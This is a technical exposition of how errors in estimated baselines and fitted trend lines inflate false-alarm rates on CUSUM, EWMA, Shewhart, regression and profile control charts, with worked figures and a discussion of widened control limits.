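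An index of pig diseases in the United States still applies C1 to weekly counts, with a baseline of seven readings and a limit of three standard deviations. *Generation of an Etiology Index Based on Confirmed Tissue Diagnosis Data* adds up each disease's alarms over the year and uses the total as one measure of its activity. With normal, independent counts and no outbreaks, a disease would average 0.8 alarms a year, instead of the 0.07 that the nominal rate implies. A difference of one or two alarms between two diseases could therefore easily be chance.

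## A CUSUM chart run on an estimated mean

The main EARS methods compare each day's count separately with a baseline of only a week. A CUSUM chart with a fixed baseline carries deviations over from one reading to the next, so any error in the baseline mean accumulates. Such an error does fairly little harm on a two-sided Shewhart chart, but on a CUSUM chart it can cut the average run length (ARL) to a fraction of its nominal value, even if the analyst knows the standard deviation exactly.

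### The same error at every step

Suppose a process has a true mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2, and an analyst's 25 baseline readings average 49.6. The standard error of that average is 2/√25, or 0.4, so the estimate is one standard error too low. When the analyst subtracts 49.6 from each new reading and divides by 2, a reading at the true mean of 50 has a standardised deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.

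An upper CUSUM with k = 0.5 should fall by 0.5 per reading on average while the process is in control. This one falls by only 0.3 because of the error in the estimated mean. Without resets to zero, that error would add 2 to the sum over ten readings, half of a limit of h = 4. The resets discard some of this, but the error starts to build up again with the next reading.

The general form comes from Jones, Champ and Rigdon (2001), in *Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated*. With m baseline readings, the standardised deviation that the analyst calculates at time t is

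zₜ = (vₜ − Z/√m) / Q.

Here vₜ is the deviation that the analyst would calculate with the true mean and standard deviation, Z is the error in the baseline mean, counted in standard errors, and Q is the estimated standard deviation divided by the true one. Only vₜ changes from reading to reading. The term Z/√m is a constant, so its effect on the chart is the same as that of a small permanent shift in the process. An analyst who had the mean exactly right would see the same pattern if the process had really moved by that amount. (On a trend, an error in the slope does more damage still, because it grows with time.)

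The formula also holds for a chart of subgroup means, with m as the number of subgroups. The shift does not depend on subgroup size, because averaging five readings makes the baseline mean more precise but also reduces the scatter of the plotted points by the same factor. Relative to that scatter, 25 subgroups of five estimate the mean no better than 25 single readings, although they do give a better estimate of the standard deviation.

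An EWMA chart has the same weakness, because averaging past readings reduces random variation but not a constant error in the estimated mean. With a common setting, λ = 0.1 and a nominal ARL of 200, the limits lie only 0.56 standard deviations of a single reading from the centre. An error of 0.2 standard deviations is more than a third of that distance, compared with 7% on a Shewhart chart with the same nominal ARL, where the limits are at 2.81.

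### What one standard error does to the ARL

Siegmund's approximation gives the size of the effect. If the analyst has underestimated the mean by δ standard deviations, the downward pull on the sum is d = k − δ instead of k, and the formula becomes

ARL ≈ (eᵇ − b − 1) / (2d²), where b = 2d(h + 1.166).

δ is negative for an overestimate. According to Does and colleagues, later researchers compared formulas of this kind with a slower numerical method and found them very accurate for charts designed to detect small and moderate shifts.

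When the mean is known, an upper CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4 has an average run length of about 338 readings before a false alarm. In that case, the sum drifts down by an average of 0.5 standard deviations per reading, before any reset at zero. If the mean is estimated from 25 readings and is one standard error too low, the error is 0.2 standard deviations. This reduces the drift to 0.3 and the average run length to about 100. With eight readings, one standard error is 0.354 standard deviations, which reduces the drift to 0.146 and the average run length to about 47.

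The next table adds longer baselines and, for comparison, a Shewhart chart with only an upper limit. The limit is set at 2.75 standard deviations so that the chart's nominal ARL is also 338. The standard deviation is known throughout.

| Baseline readings | CUSUM, mean one standard error too low | CUSUM, mean one standard error too high | Shewhart, mean one standard error too low |
|---|---|---|---|
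| 8 | 47 | about 4,600 | 122 |
| 25 | 100 | about 1,400 | 187 |
| 100 | 179 | 674 | 250 |
| 400 | 244 | 474 | 290 |
| Mean known | 338 | 338 | 338 |

About one analyst in six will underestimate the mean by at least one standard error, and another one in six will overestimate it by at least that much. With 25 readings, about a third of analysts will therefore have a chart whose ARL is either below 100 or above 1,400.

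If the underestimate reaches 0.5, it cancels k. The sum then has no tendency to return to zero, and it crosses the limit after about 27 readings on average. This happens to about 8% of analysts with eight baseline readings and fewer than 1% of those with 25.

With a baseline this short, the analyst would also have to estimate the standard deviation. If the mean estimated from eight readings is one standard error too low and the estimated standard deviation is 20% too low, both within the ordinary range of error, the ARL drops from 47 to about 22.

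Overestimating the mean makes the chart slower to detect a real rise, though the delay is modest. After a rise of one standard deviation, a chart with the correct mean takes about eight readings to raise an alarm. If the estimate is one standard error too high, the chart takes about 12 readings with a baseline of 25 readings and about 17 with a baseline of eight. In both cases the ARL without a change grows by a much larger factor, because it depends exponentially on the pull.

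The effect of an error in the estimated mean also depends on the size of shift the chart is designed to detect. Suppose the estimate is 0.2 standard deviations too low, and three upward charts each have a nominal ARL of 200. The ARL falls to about 58 for a CUSUM chart with k = 0.25, which is designed for shifts of half a standard deviation, to about 70 for one with k = 0.5, and to 114 for a one-sided Shewhart chart. A chart sensitive enough to detect small changes in the process also reacts to small errors in its baseline. Does and colleagues expect CUSUM charts with larger values of k, which ignore changes too small to matter in practice, to be less affected by estimation error, but they say this still needs study.

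### Three charts on the same baselines

Before 2001, most published ARLs for charts with memory assumed a known mean and standard deviation. Jones and colleagues then derived the run-length distribution of the EWMA chart with estimated parameters, and found that estimation can cause substantially more frequent false alarms and also make the chart less sensitive to real changes. The same three statisticians extended the work to the CUSUM, the other main chart with memory, in *The Run Length Distribution of the CUSUM Chart with Estimated Parameters* (Jones-Farmer, Champ and Rigdon, 2004). Their chart is Page's CUSUM with the baseline estimates substituted for the true values. Dunbar (2007) writes out both its upward and its downward version in *Analysis and Design of One- and Two-Sided Cusum Charts*. The 2004 paper gave a method for approximating the chart's whole run-length distribution, which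 made it possible to calculate the effect of a given baseline error.

Unlike those two papers, Zwetsloot and Woodall's *A Head-to-Head Comparative Study of Control Charts based on Estimated Parameters* (2017) compared Shewhart, CUSUM and EWMA charts on identical baselines. All three charts were two-sided and had a nominal ARL of 200. The Shewhart limits were at 2.807 standard deviations, the CUSUM had k = 0.5 and h = 4.17, and the EWMA had λ = 0.1. Zwetsloot and Woodall simulated 50,000 baselines, estimated the mean and standard deviation from each, and calculated each chart's ARL conditional on those estimates. Each baseline contained 50 or 100 samples, either single readings or subgroups of five.

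The Shewhart chart varied most from baseline to baseline. The standard deviation of its conditional ARL was 66 with 100 subgroups of five. With 50 single readings, it was 1,362, almost seven times the ARL the chart was designed to have. For single readings, the plotted ARLs reached about 2,500 for the Shewhart chart and only about 1,000 for the EWMA, with the CUSUM between the two.

Error in the estimated mean had almost no influence on the Shewhart chart. Nearly all of that chart's variation came from the estimated standard deviation. Both errors affected the other two charts, whose ARL fell as the error in the mean grew.

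The two findings are consistent once the errors are combined. The table below uses the normal distribution for the two-sided Shewhart chart and Siegmund's formula for each side of the CUSUM. The baseline is 50 single readings, so one standard error of the mean is 0.14 standard deviations. An error in the standard deviation multiplies both k and h by Q.

| Error in the baseline | Shewhart ARL | CUSUM ARL |
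|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 |
| Mean off by one standard error | 184 | 140 |
| Standard deviation 20% too low | 40 | 50 |
| Standard deviation 20% too low and mean off | 38 | 42 |
| Standard deviation 20% too high | 1,320 | 1,130 |
| Standard deviation 20% too high and mean off | 1,180 | 620 |

When the mean is right, the estimated standard deviation affects the Shewhart and CUSUM charts in much the same way, and Zwetsloot and Woodall likewise found nearly equal ARLs in that case. An error in the mean makes little difference to the Shewhart chart because the chart has no memory and because moving its centre brings one limit nearer and takes the other farther away. On the CUSUM, alarms on the upward side increase too fast for the downward side to offset them.

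The difference between the two charts is greatest where the ARL is long. A Shewhart chart whose limits are too wide keeps its very long ARL even when the estimated mean is wrong, but an ordinary error in the mean cuts the ARL of a CUSUM with the same wide limits by almost half. The CUSUM's conditional ARLs are less spread out largely because these errors shorten the longest ones. The smaller spread does not protect the user from false alarms, since the CUSUM's ARL was lower than that of the Shewhart chart built from the same data for nearly every simulated baseline.

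The Shewhart chart's tolerance also depends on having two limits. With only an upper limit, nothing offsets an underestimated mean, which is why the figure for the one-sided Shewhart chart in the earlier table fell from 338 to 187 with 25 baseline readings. Anyone who watches only for an acceleration has the same problem, whichever chart they use.

Zwetsloot and Woodall also found, to their surprise, that the CUSUM's ARL, averaged over baselines, was above 200 for single readings but below 200 for subgroups of five, which contain five times as much data. The formula for zₜ suggests why. As on a two-sided Shewhart chart, errors in the standard deviation raise the average ARL and errors in the mean lower it. Using subgroups reduces the errors in the standard deviation but doesn't change how much errors in the mean affect zₜ. If the standard deviation were exactly right and the mean were estimated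 from 50 samples, the average ARL would be about 156.

Earlier comparisons, which assumed known values, had mostly concluded that CUSUM and EWMA charts perform about equally well. With estimated values, the CUSUM's ARL was nearly always higher, often by a wide margin. Zwetsloot and Woodall then scored each pair of charts. If both ARLs were above 200, the one closer to 200 counted as better, and differences of up to 10 counted as a tie. By this rule, the CUSUM was worse than the EWMA for 45.3% of the baselines of 50 single readings and 23.7% of those of 50 subgroups. But the rule ranks a chart with an ARL of 400 below one with an ARL of 300, although the first gives fewer false alarms. A user who mainly wants to avoid false alarms would often reverse the ranking. Part of the difference may come from the settings, since an EWMA with λ = 0.1 is designed to detect slightly smaller shifts than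 a CUSUM with k = 0.5, and so is more sensitive to an error in the mean.

### How long a baseline would have to be

In *CUSUM Charts with Controlled Conditional Performance Under Estimated Parameters* (2016), Saleh and three colleagues found that making different users' CUSUM charts behave alike would take an impractically large amount of baseline data. Saleh had studied the same problem for Shewhart charts a year earlier. They proposed adjusting the limits by bootstrap instead, a method better discussed with the monitoring of heart surgery.

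By Siegmund's formula, an error of 0.01 standard deviations in the estimated mean changes the ARL of an upper CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4 by between 6% and 7%. To be 90% confident that the ARL is at least 90% of its nominal 338, an analyst needs to be 90% confident that the estimate is no more than 0.016 standard deviations below the true mean. That takes about 6,500 baseline readings, even if the standard deviation is known. Requiring only 80% of the nominal ARL, with the same confidence, still takes about 1,400. Subgrouping does not help, because these figures refer to plotted points, so the factory would need 6,500 or 1,400 subgroups.

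The amount of baseline data needed also depends on how one measures the effect of estimation. Saleh and her co-authors used the standard deviation of the conditional ARL, which treats an ARL that is too high the same as one that is too low. *An alternative design of the two-sided CUSUM chart for monitoring the mean* (2019) applied the exceedance criterion, which requires the conditional ARL to be at least a stated value with a stated probability, such as 90%. According to Does and colleagues, this criterion required even larger baselines than the standard deviation did.

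According to Does and colleagues, EWMA charts also need impractically large baselines to bring a user's ARL near its intended value. Zwetsloot and Woodall found a smaller spread of ARLs for this chart, but many of those ARLs can still be well below 200.

A trend with 8 or 11 points has far fewer readings than these numbers, and so does a factory with 25. The table of baseline lengths shows that performance improves slowly as the baseline grows. Even with 400 readings, one analyst in six has an ARL below 244, compared with the nominal 338.

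### Short production runs

Tran (2026) appears to give a milder result. In *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization*, Tran designed a CUSUM for production runs that end after 30 inspections. The chart monitors the ratio of two measurements, such as the amounts of two ingredients in packaged food. An ordinary ARL of several hundred means little in such a short run, so Tran used a truncated ARL, which counts a run without an alarm as 31, and set its target at 30.

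Tran simulated 200 baselines for each design, estimated the chart's settings from each baseline, and calculated the resulting chart's true truncated ARL. With 25 baseline samples of five or ten items, this ARL averaged about 29.1 and ranged from about 24 to 31 across charts, leaving out the highest and lowest 5%. With 100 samples, the range was about 28 to 31. Tran recommends at least 100 samples when the target must hold reliably.

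A fall from 30 to 24 looks like a loss of a fifth. But the measure has a ceiling of 31, and a chart can reach 30 only if almost every run ends without an alarm. If the probability of a false alarm were p at each inspection, the truncated ARL would be

(1 − (1 − p)³¹) / p.

A truncated ARL of 30 then corresponds to a p of about 0.0022, an ordinary ARL of about 455 and a false alarm in about 6% of production runs. For a truncated ARL of 24, p is about 0.018, the ordinary ARL is 56 and about 42% of runs include a false alarm. The false-alarm rate at the bottom of Tran's range is therefore about eight times the intended rate. At the top of the range, a truncated ARL of 30.98 corresponds to an ordinary ARL of roughly 20,000. The conversion is approximate, since a CUSUM that starts from zero is less likely to signal in its first few inspections, but it shows that small differences in truncated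 ARL near the ceiling can correspond to large differences in ordinary ARL.

The study also leaves out error in the estimated mean, which degrades a CUSUM most. Tran estimated the variability of the two measurements and the correlation between them, but took the normal value of their ratio as known. This is reasonable where a recipe fixes the ratio in advance, but the centre of a historical trend has to be estimated from the same few points as everything else. For the upper CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4, the same conversion gives a truncated ARL of 29.7 over 30 readings when the mean is known. If the mean is estimated from eight readings and is one standard error too low, the truncated ARL falls to 22.9 and the ordinary ARL falls from 338 to 47.

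## A trend line fitted to eight points and projected forward

Unlike the charts discussed so far, which compare new readings with a flat centre line, a trend chart compares them with a sloping one. An error in the estimated slope puts the projected line further from the true trend over time, so the false-alarm rate keeps rising for as long as the line is used.

### Regression control charts

In *The Regression Control Chart* (1969), Mandel combined linear regression with control-chart theory to monitor working hours where the workload varied. His examples came from the US Post Office Department. More mail takes more hours, so a week with unusually high hours may be normal. On Mandel's chart, a regression line gives the expected hours for each workload, and two limits run parallel to it.

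The idea is older than this chart, which later work usually treats as the original. Sandon (1956), in *A Regression Control Chart for use in Personnel Selection*, applied it to candidates from different schools. Mansfield and Wein (1958), in *A Regression Control Chart for Costs*, applied it to the costs of a freight yard and called the idea "not new", though they found few published examples.

Parallel limits work reasonably well if the analyst has plenty of data and future workloads stay within the range of past ones. If the baseline weeks ran from 40 to 60 million letters, most later weeks will also fall in that range, where the line is most accurate. On a trend chart, the horizontal axis is time, so every new point lies outside the range of the baseline, and each lies farther outside than the one before.

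As late as 2004, Shu, Tsung and Tsui wrote in *Run Length Performance of Regression Control Charts with Estimated Parameters* that little was known about how a regression control chart performs when estimates replace the true parameter values.

### The error of a projected line

Suppose a quantity rises along a straight line, and each measurement deviates from the line by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. An analyst fits a line by least squares to the measurements at times 1 to 8, then compares the measurements at times 9, 10 and so on with the projected line. Every alarm is false because the true line never changes.

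The mean of the eight times, t̄, is 4.5, and the fitted line passes through the mean measurement ȳ at that time. Its slope is

b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)yᵢ / Sxx, where Sxx = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)².

Sxx measures how widely the baseline points are spread in time, and for eight equally spaced points it is 42. The forecast for a later time t is ȳ + b(t − t̄). Three errors separate this forecast from the new measurement:

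- The new measurement has its own scatter, with variance σ².
- The mean of the n baseline measurements has variance σ²/n, which is an error in the level of the line.
- The slope has variance σ²/Sxx. The forecast multiplies the slope by the distance t − t̄, so this error contributes a variance of σ²(t − t̄)²/Sxx.

The errors in level and slope are uncorrelated, because the weights tᵢ − t̄ in the slope formula add up to zero. The scatter of the new point is independent of both. The variances therefore add, and the variance of the forecast error is

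σ²(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/Sxx).

With eight points, the level term is 0.125 at every projected point. The slope term is 0.48 at point 9, 1.34 at point 12 and 3.15 at point 16, and it is the largest of the three terms from point 11 onwards. By point 16 the forecast error has a standard deviation of 2.07σ, about twice that of the measurements.

The points at the ends of the baseline have the most influence on the slope. If the eighth measurement is one σ too low by chance, it lowers the whole line by 0.125σ at its centre and the slope by 3.5/42, or 0.083σ per step. At point 16, which is eight steps past the baseline and 11.5 from its centre, the forecast is then 1.08σ too low, slightly more than the original error. The first point has almost as much influence on this forecast, in the opposite direction. This matters for capability indices, whose earliest scores tend to be the least precise.

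### False alarms against a three-sigma limit

The analyst does not know σ, so they estimate it from the scatter of the eight points around the fitted line. Fitting a line uses two degrees of freedom, so the estimate s has six. The forecast error, divided by s and by the square root of the bracket in the variance formula, follows Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom.

Suppose the analyst places an upper plug-in limit three estimated standard deviations above the line and parallel to it, as on Mandel's chart. A point triggers an alarm when the t variable exceeds 3 divided by that square root. This threshold falls from 2.37 at point 9 to 1.45 at point 16.

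| Point | Standard deviation of forecast error | False-alarm probability, σ known | False-alarm probability, σ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.27σ | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| 12 | 1.57σ | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| 16 | 2.07σ | 7.3% | 9.8% |
| 20 | 2.62σ | 12.6% | 14.8% |
| True line and σ known | 1.00σ | – | 0.135% |

The false-alarm probability is 21 times the nominal rate at point 9 and 73 times at point 16. If the analyst knew the true line and estimated only the standard deviation σ, the probability would be 1.2% at every point. The errors in the line and in σ therefore contribute about equally to the excess at point 9, but later most of it comes from the error in the line.

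A flat centre line estimated from eight readings would give a false-alarm rate of 1.3%, however long monitoring continued. A fitted trend line already gives twice that rate at the first new point. Estimating the baseline from n equally spaced points adds about 4/n to the variance at the next point for a trend line, and 1/n for a flat line. A trend line therefore needs about four times as many points to forecast the next reading as well as a flat line does.

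Over points 9 to 16, the expected number of false alarms is 0.48, compared with a nominal 0.011. Fewer than 48% of analysts will get any, because an analyst whose line is too shallow, or whose s is too small, is likely to get several.

Lengthening the baseline helps more here than it does on a flat chart. The standard error of the slope falls in proportion to n^(−1.5), so doubling the number of points cuts it by almost two-thirds. With 16 baseline points, the false-alarm probability is 0.9% at the next point and 2.0% eight points ahead, compared with 2.8% and 9.8% with eight baseline points. But even 0.9% is seven times the nominal rate, and the extra eight points would take two years to collect in a quarterly series.

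With straight, parallel limits, false alarms become more likely over time because the forecast error grows while the limits stay the same distance from the line. Wade and Woodall (1993) proposed limits based on prediction error in *A Review and Analysis of Cause-Selecting Control Charts*, for a related chart that separates problems in incoming material from problems in the current operation.

### A CUSUM of the residuals

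To detect a gradual acceleration, an analyst may prefer a CUSUM of the residuals to a three-sigma limit. *CUSUM chart based on linear regression model*, a worked example for the statistical software package spcadjust, sets up such a chart.

In that example the baseline has 1,000 observations, and the explanatory variables vary at random around fixed averages. An error in one of the slopes makes some residuals too high and others too low, and these errors mostly cancel in the sum. With a trend line, the explanatory variable is time, which only increases, so an error in the slope pushes every later residual in the same direction.

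With eight baseline points, the standard error of the slope is σ/√42, or 0.154σ per step, which is 15% of the slope if the quantity rises by one σ per step. Suppose the analyst's slope is one standard error too low and everything else is right, including σ. At point 9, which is 4.5 steps from the centre of the baseline, the mean residual is then 0.69σ instead of zero. This is more than the usual reference value of k = 0.5, so the cumulative sum tends to rise from the first new point. The mean residual grows to 1.16σ at point 12 and 1.77σ at point 16.

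Without random scatter, the sum would increase by 0.19 at point 9, 0.35 at point 10 and 0.50 at point 11, and would pass a limit of h = 4 at point 15, the seventh new point. With scatter, the alarm may come earlier or later, but more than half of such charts will have signalled by point 15. If the chart used the true line instead of the fitted one, it would run for about 338 points on average before a false alarm.

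Smaller errors in the slope take longer to cause an alarm. The table assumes that the level and σ are exactly right.

| Slope too low by | Analysts with an error at least this large in this direction | Mean residual first exceeds 0.5σ | Sum would pass 4 without scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 standard errors | 40% | Point 18 | Point 32 |
| 0.5 standard errors | 31% | Point 11 | Point 21 |
| 1 standard error | 16% | Point 9 | Point 15 |
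| 2 standard errors | 2% | Point 9 | Point 12 |

Errors in the line's level also matter, mostly at the beginning. With errors in both slope and level included, 26% of analysts start monitoring with a mean residual above 0.5σ. This share rises to 39% by point 16 and approaches 50% over time. With a flat baseline estimated from eight readings, it stays at 8%.

A fitted slope that is even slightly too low must eventually trigger an alarm. The mean residual grows without limit, so it eventually exceeds k, after which the sum rises faster and faster until it passes h. The Shewhart chart must also eventually trigger an alarm. If the slope is one standard error too low and σ is known, a new point triggers an alarm with probability 1.1% at point 9, 3.3% at point 12 and 11% at point 16. By point 24 the mean residual has reached three σ, and a new point has a 50% chance of exceeding the limit although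 the underlying trend has not changed.

A flat chart that checks normally distributed readings will also give a false alarm eventually, since a large enough deviation is always possible. But if its baseline is accurate, the first one usually takes hundreds of readings to appear. On the trend chart, the probability of a false alarm at each new point rises towards 100%, and how soon it comes depends mainly on the size of the slope error.

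The other half of analysts overestimate the slope. Their new points tend to fall further and further below the projection, so a chart with only an upper limit becomes less likely to signal at each step and may never do so. These analysts have few false alarms, but they may also miss a real acceleration. If the trend steepened by as much as they had overestimated its slope, the new points would run parallel to their line. A two-sided chart is certain to signal eventually, whichever way the slope is wrong. If the slope is too high, the alarm will probably come from the lower limit and suggest a slowdown.

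Averages over all analysts are misleading for an upward chart because some charts may never signal. This makes the unconditional average run length (ARL) infinite, even though half of the charts are certain to give a false alarm, many of them within a few points.

An alarm is certain only if the line stays fixed. An analyst who refits it after each new point can correct an error in the slope, but risks absorbing a real change into the baseline. Self-starting charts carry the same risk.

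### Charts that receive a whole curve each time

Most research on monitoring regression lines deals with a different problem, called profile monitoring. For example, a car factory may measure each engine's torque at a series of speeds, which gives a curve for each engine. The factory fits a baseline curve to a number of good engines, then checks whether each new engine's curve has the same shape.

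Ghasemi Eshkaftaki, Zeinal Hamadani and Ahmadi Yazdi (2021), in *Evaluating Parameter Estimation Effect on the Polynomial Profile Monitoring Methods' Phase II*, simulated such charts for a gently bending curve measured at ten fixed positions. They set limits that would give an average run length (ARL) of 200 if the true curve were known. They then estimated the curve from baselines of 30 to 5,000 curves and averaged the ARL of the resulting charts over 10,000 baselines of each size.

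The study compares three charts. The first uses a separate EWMA for each coefficient of the curve and another for the scatter, the second applies the exponential averaging twice, and the third combines everything into a single EWMA statistic. The table shows the average ARLs when the analyst pools all the baseline curves in one regression.

| Baseline curves | Separate EWMAs | Double EWMAs | Combined EWMA |
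|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 109 | 92 | 182 |
| 100 | 158 | 145 | 191 |
| 500 | 190 | 185 | 198 |
| 5,000 | 199 | 199 | 200 |

Even with thirty curves, which contain 300 measurements, the ARL of two of the charts falls by about half. The combined chart does much better on average, but its ARL varies between baselines with a standard deviation of 51, so some users will still have far more false alarms than they planned for. Ghasemi Eshkaftaki and colleagues report that Mahmoud earlier found strong effects of estimation for straight-line profiles too.

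They also tried fitting each baseline curve separately and averaging the coefficients. With 30 curves, the average ARLs were 39, 31 and 177. It is puzzling that these differ from the pooled results, because when every curve has the same ten positions, averaging the separate fits gives exactly the same coefficients as pooling the data. The difference must come from the estimate of the scatter or from some detail of the simulation. They recommend pooling but do not explain the difference, so the pooled results are a safer guide.

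These charts avoid the main difficulty of a projected trend, which is extrapolation, because each new curve covers the same ten positions as the baseline curves. The analyst compares the new curve's coefficients with the baseline coefficients, and an error in the baseline slope is the same for the thousandth curve as for the first. With 30 baseline curves, that error is typically 1/√30, or about 18%, of the random variation in a single new curve's slope. It acts like the small constant shift that a misestimated mean causes on an ordinary EWMA or CUSUM chart.

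The results for profiles show that errors in fitted coefficients can greatly increase false alarms, even with hundreds of measurements and no extrapolation. They do not measure how fast the problem grows on a trend, because a trend produces only one curve, and new points extend that curve instead of repeating it.

### When successive deviations are related

The calculations so far assume that each point's deviation from the true line is independent of the others. In many series, part of one deviation carries over into the next, so consecutive points tend to fall on the same side of the true line. A run like this near the end of the baseline tilts the fitted line.

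Suppose the correlation between neighbouring deviations is 0.5 and halves with each further step. The variance formula no longer holds, because it assumes the deviations are independent. The standard error of the slope rises from 0.154σ to 0.200σ per step. The fitted line also follows the runs of high and low points, so the points lie closer to it than to the true line. On average s² is 64% of σ², which makes s about 20% too small.

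At point 9 the correlation makes the forecast error slightly smaller than it would be with independent scatter, because the new point shares part of the last baseline point's deviation, which has also pulled the fitted line in its direction. The underestimate of σ outweighs this, so the false-alarm probability is roughly 4% instead of 2.8%. By point 16 the correlation no longer reduces the forecast error, and the probability is about 20% instead of 9.8%.

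An analyst would struggle to detect correlation between neighbouring deviations from eight points. When the deviations are independent, neighbouring residuals from the fitted line have an average correlation of −0.25, because fitting a line through the middle of the data makes the residuals alternate somewhat. If the true correlation is 0.5, the average correlation between neighbouring residuals is about zero, so an analyst who checked them would probably conclude that the deviations were independent.

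The points' deviations from the line may be correlated partly because of how the points were chosen. If a trend in AI capabilities is fitted only to record-setting models, each score must exceed the one before, so the scores can't scatter independently around the line.

Profile charts face the same problem but have more data to deal with it. *Monitoring simple linear profiles in the presence of within- and between-profile autocorrelation* (2023) simulated correlation among the points of one profile and between consecutive profiles, and examined how it affected the estimated coefficients and four charts. Ghasemi Eshkaftaki and colleagues left it to future research to study correlated data together with estimated coefficients for curves like those in their own study.

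### When the true trend is curved

A straight line may also be the wrong shape. Suppose the quantity has always accelerated slightly, with a curvature term of 0.05σ(t − 4.5)² added to a straight trend. The best straight line through the first eight points then differs from the true curve by at most 0.35σ at those points, which is easy to miss among random deviations of one σ. The gap grows to 0.75σ at point 9, 2.55σ at point 12 and 6.35σ at point 16, where an alarm is more than 90% likely.

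On a control chart, such an alarm is false because the process is still behaving as it did during the baseline. Growth is faster than the line implies, but it began to accelerate before monitoring started, so an analyst who reads the alarm as evidence of a recent change would be mistaken.

Fitting a curve instead of a line helps little, because eight points provide little information about curvature. The standard error of the curvature coefficient is 0.077σ, so a significance test would rarely detect a true value of 0.05σ. Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into a straight line, but an analyst often cannot tell from such a short baseline whether the trend is straighter on the original or the logarithmic scale.

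Fitting a curve when the true trend is straight also makes the forecasts much less certain. The estimated curvature adds a term to the variance of the forecast error that grows with the fourth power of the distance from the baseline. The table shows the results for a straight true trend with independent scatter and a plug-in limit of three estimated standard deviations.

| Point | Forecast error, straight line | Forecast error, curve | False alarms, straight line | False alarms, curve |
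|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.27σ | 1.72σ | 2.8% | 7.0% |
| 16 | 2.07σ | 10.0σ | 9.8% | 39% |

With a fitted curve, the false-alarm probability at point 16 is not far from 50%, the probability if the limit were placed directly on the forecast. The analyst must therefore choose between a straight line that may have the wrong shape and a curve that eight points cannot estimate accurately enough to project to point 16.

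## Limits widened by formula

An analyst who cannot collect a longer baseline can allow for estimation error by widening the limits. For normal data, a formula gives the amount of widening, but the analyst first has to choose whether to control the average false-alarm rate over all the baselines that might have been drawn or the rate on nearly every individual baseline. According to Does and colleagues, Willem Albers and Wilbert Kallenberg proposed corrections of both kinds in the early 2000s.

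### Two corrections for a Shewhart chart

The average rate is the easier one to restore, because the t distribution already describes it. A new in-control reading exceeds x̄ + Ks with probability 0.00135, averaged over baselines, if

K = t × √(1 + 1/m),

where t is the value that a Student's t variable with m − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds with probability 0.00135. For 25 single readings t is 3.345, so K is 3.41 instead of 3. The same K serves for a lower limit.

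*Correction factors for Shewhart and control charts to achieve desired unconditional ARL* (2016) traces corrections for the average rate back to at least Hillier in 1969. Albers and Kallenberg (2004), in *Estimation in Shewhart control charts*, developed correction terms for common baseline sizes. Such a term can be small, since expanding the exact formula for large m gives a K of roughly 3 + 9/m. An earlier version of the paper, *Estimation in Shewhart control charts* (2000), concluded that corrected limits could lower the usual recommended minimum from 300 readings to 40.

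That advice concerns the average. On a two-sided chart with 25 readings and K = 3.41, about a quarter of users still have a false-alarm rate above the nominal 0.27%, because they underestimate the standard deviation by more than the wider limits can offset. With plug-in limits, the share is about 59%.

The exceedance criterion, as used here, requires a conditional average run length (ARL) of at least 370 with 90% probability, which directly limits the share of charts that fall short. Goedhart, Schoonhoven and Does (2017), in *Guaranteed In-Control Performance for the Shewhart X and X Control Charts*, derived limits that meet this criterion without simulation. Their solution involved several integrals and derivatives. A follow-up letter, *On guaranteed in-control performance for Shewhart X and X control charts* (2018), simplified it using the theory of tolerance intervals.

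A tolerance interval is a range, calculated from a sample, that contains at least a stated share of the whole population with a stated confidence. A chart has a false-alarm rate of at most 0.27% exactly when its limits contain at least 99.73% of in-control readings. So the limits that satisfy the criterion are a tolerance interval for 99.73% of the population with 90% confidence. A standard approximation for normal data is

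K = a × √((m − 1) / c).

Here c is the 10th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The number a allows for error in the centre line. It is the distance from zero that a normal variable with mean 1/√m and standard deviation 1 exceeds with probability 0.0027.

For 25 readings, a is 3.057 and c is 15.66, so K = 3.057 × 1.238 = 3.78. The factor of 1.238 accounts for most of the widening. One user in ten has an estimated standard deviation below 81% of the true value, and multiplying by 1.238 makes the limits wide enough for a user whose estimate is exactly 81%.

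| Single baseline readings | K for the average rate | K for the exceedance criterion, 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.29 | 4.61 |
| 25 | 3.41 | 3.78 |
| 40 | 3.24 | 3.57 |
| 100 | 3.09 | 3.32 |
| 1,000 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

The average-rate correction shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, while the exceedance correction shrinks more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/√m. A user who wants protection from a bad baseline therefore still needs wider limits when m is large enough that the average false-alarm rate is no longer a problem.

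Users can relax the criterion. *Shewhart control charts for dispersion adjusted for parameter estimation* (Goedhart, da Silva and colleagues, 2017), which covers charts that monitor spread, lets the user tolerate a false-alarm rate 10% or 20% above nominal. For the chart with 25 readings, a 20% allowance lowers K only from 3.78 to 3.71. Accepting 80% confidence instead of 90% lowers it to 3.52.

Correcting the unconditional ARL is a third option, but a poor one. When the baseline is short, a few charts that very rarely signal inflate that average, so bringing it back down to 370 can mean moving the limits *inwards*. The 2016 paper on correction factors reports negative corrections for small baselines. With eight readings, the unconditional ARL is infinite unless K is below √7 (about 2.65), so the corrected limits would have to be narrower than three sigma, which would make false alarms on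 the next reading even more frequent.

Knoth (2021), in *Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior*, points out that charts designed this way appear, oddly, to detect changes faster when the baseline has fewer samples. In published figures for a chart that monitors variance, with the unconditional ARL held at 370.4, the average time to detect a 20% rise in the standard deviation was 13.1 samples with a baseline of ten samples, 18.9 with 40 and 22.6 with the true value known. Detection is faster because the limits are tighter, but tighter limits also produce many more early false alarms.

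### When the data are not normal

The formulas for K assume a normal distribution, and limits three or four standard deviations out depend on its far tails. In *Nonparametric control of the conditional performance in statistical process monitoring*, Goedhart, Schoonhoven and Does (2020) tested limits designed to let 10% of users exceed a false-alarm rate of 0.27%. With 100 baseline readings, 9.9% of users exceeded that rate when the data were normal, but 98% did when the data were strongly skewed (lognormal). Increasing the skewed baseline to 2,500 readings raised the share to 99.9%, because more data only made the formula's estimate of the wrong limits more precise. Transforming the data towards normality first still left about a third of users above 0.27%.

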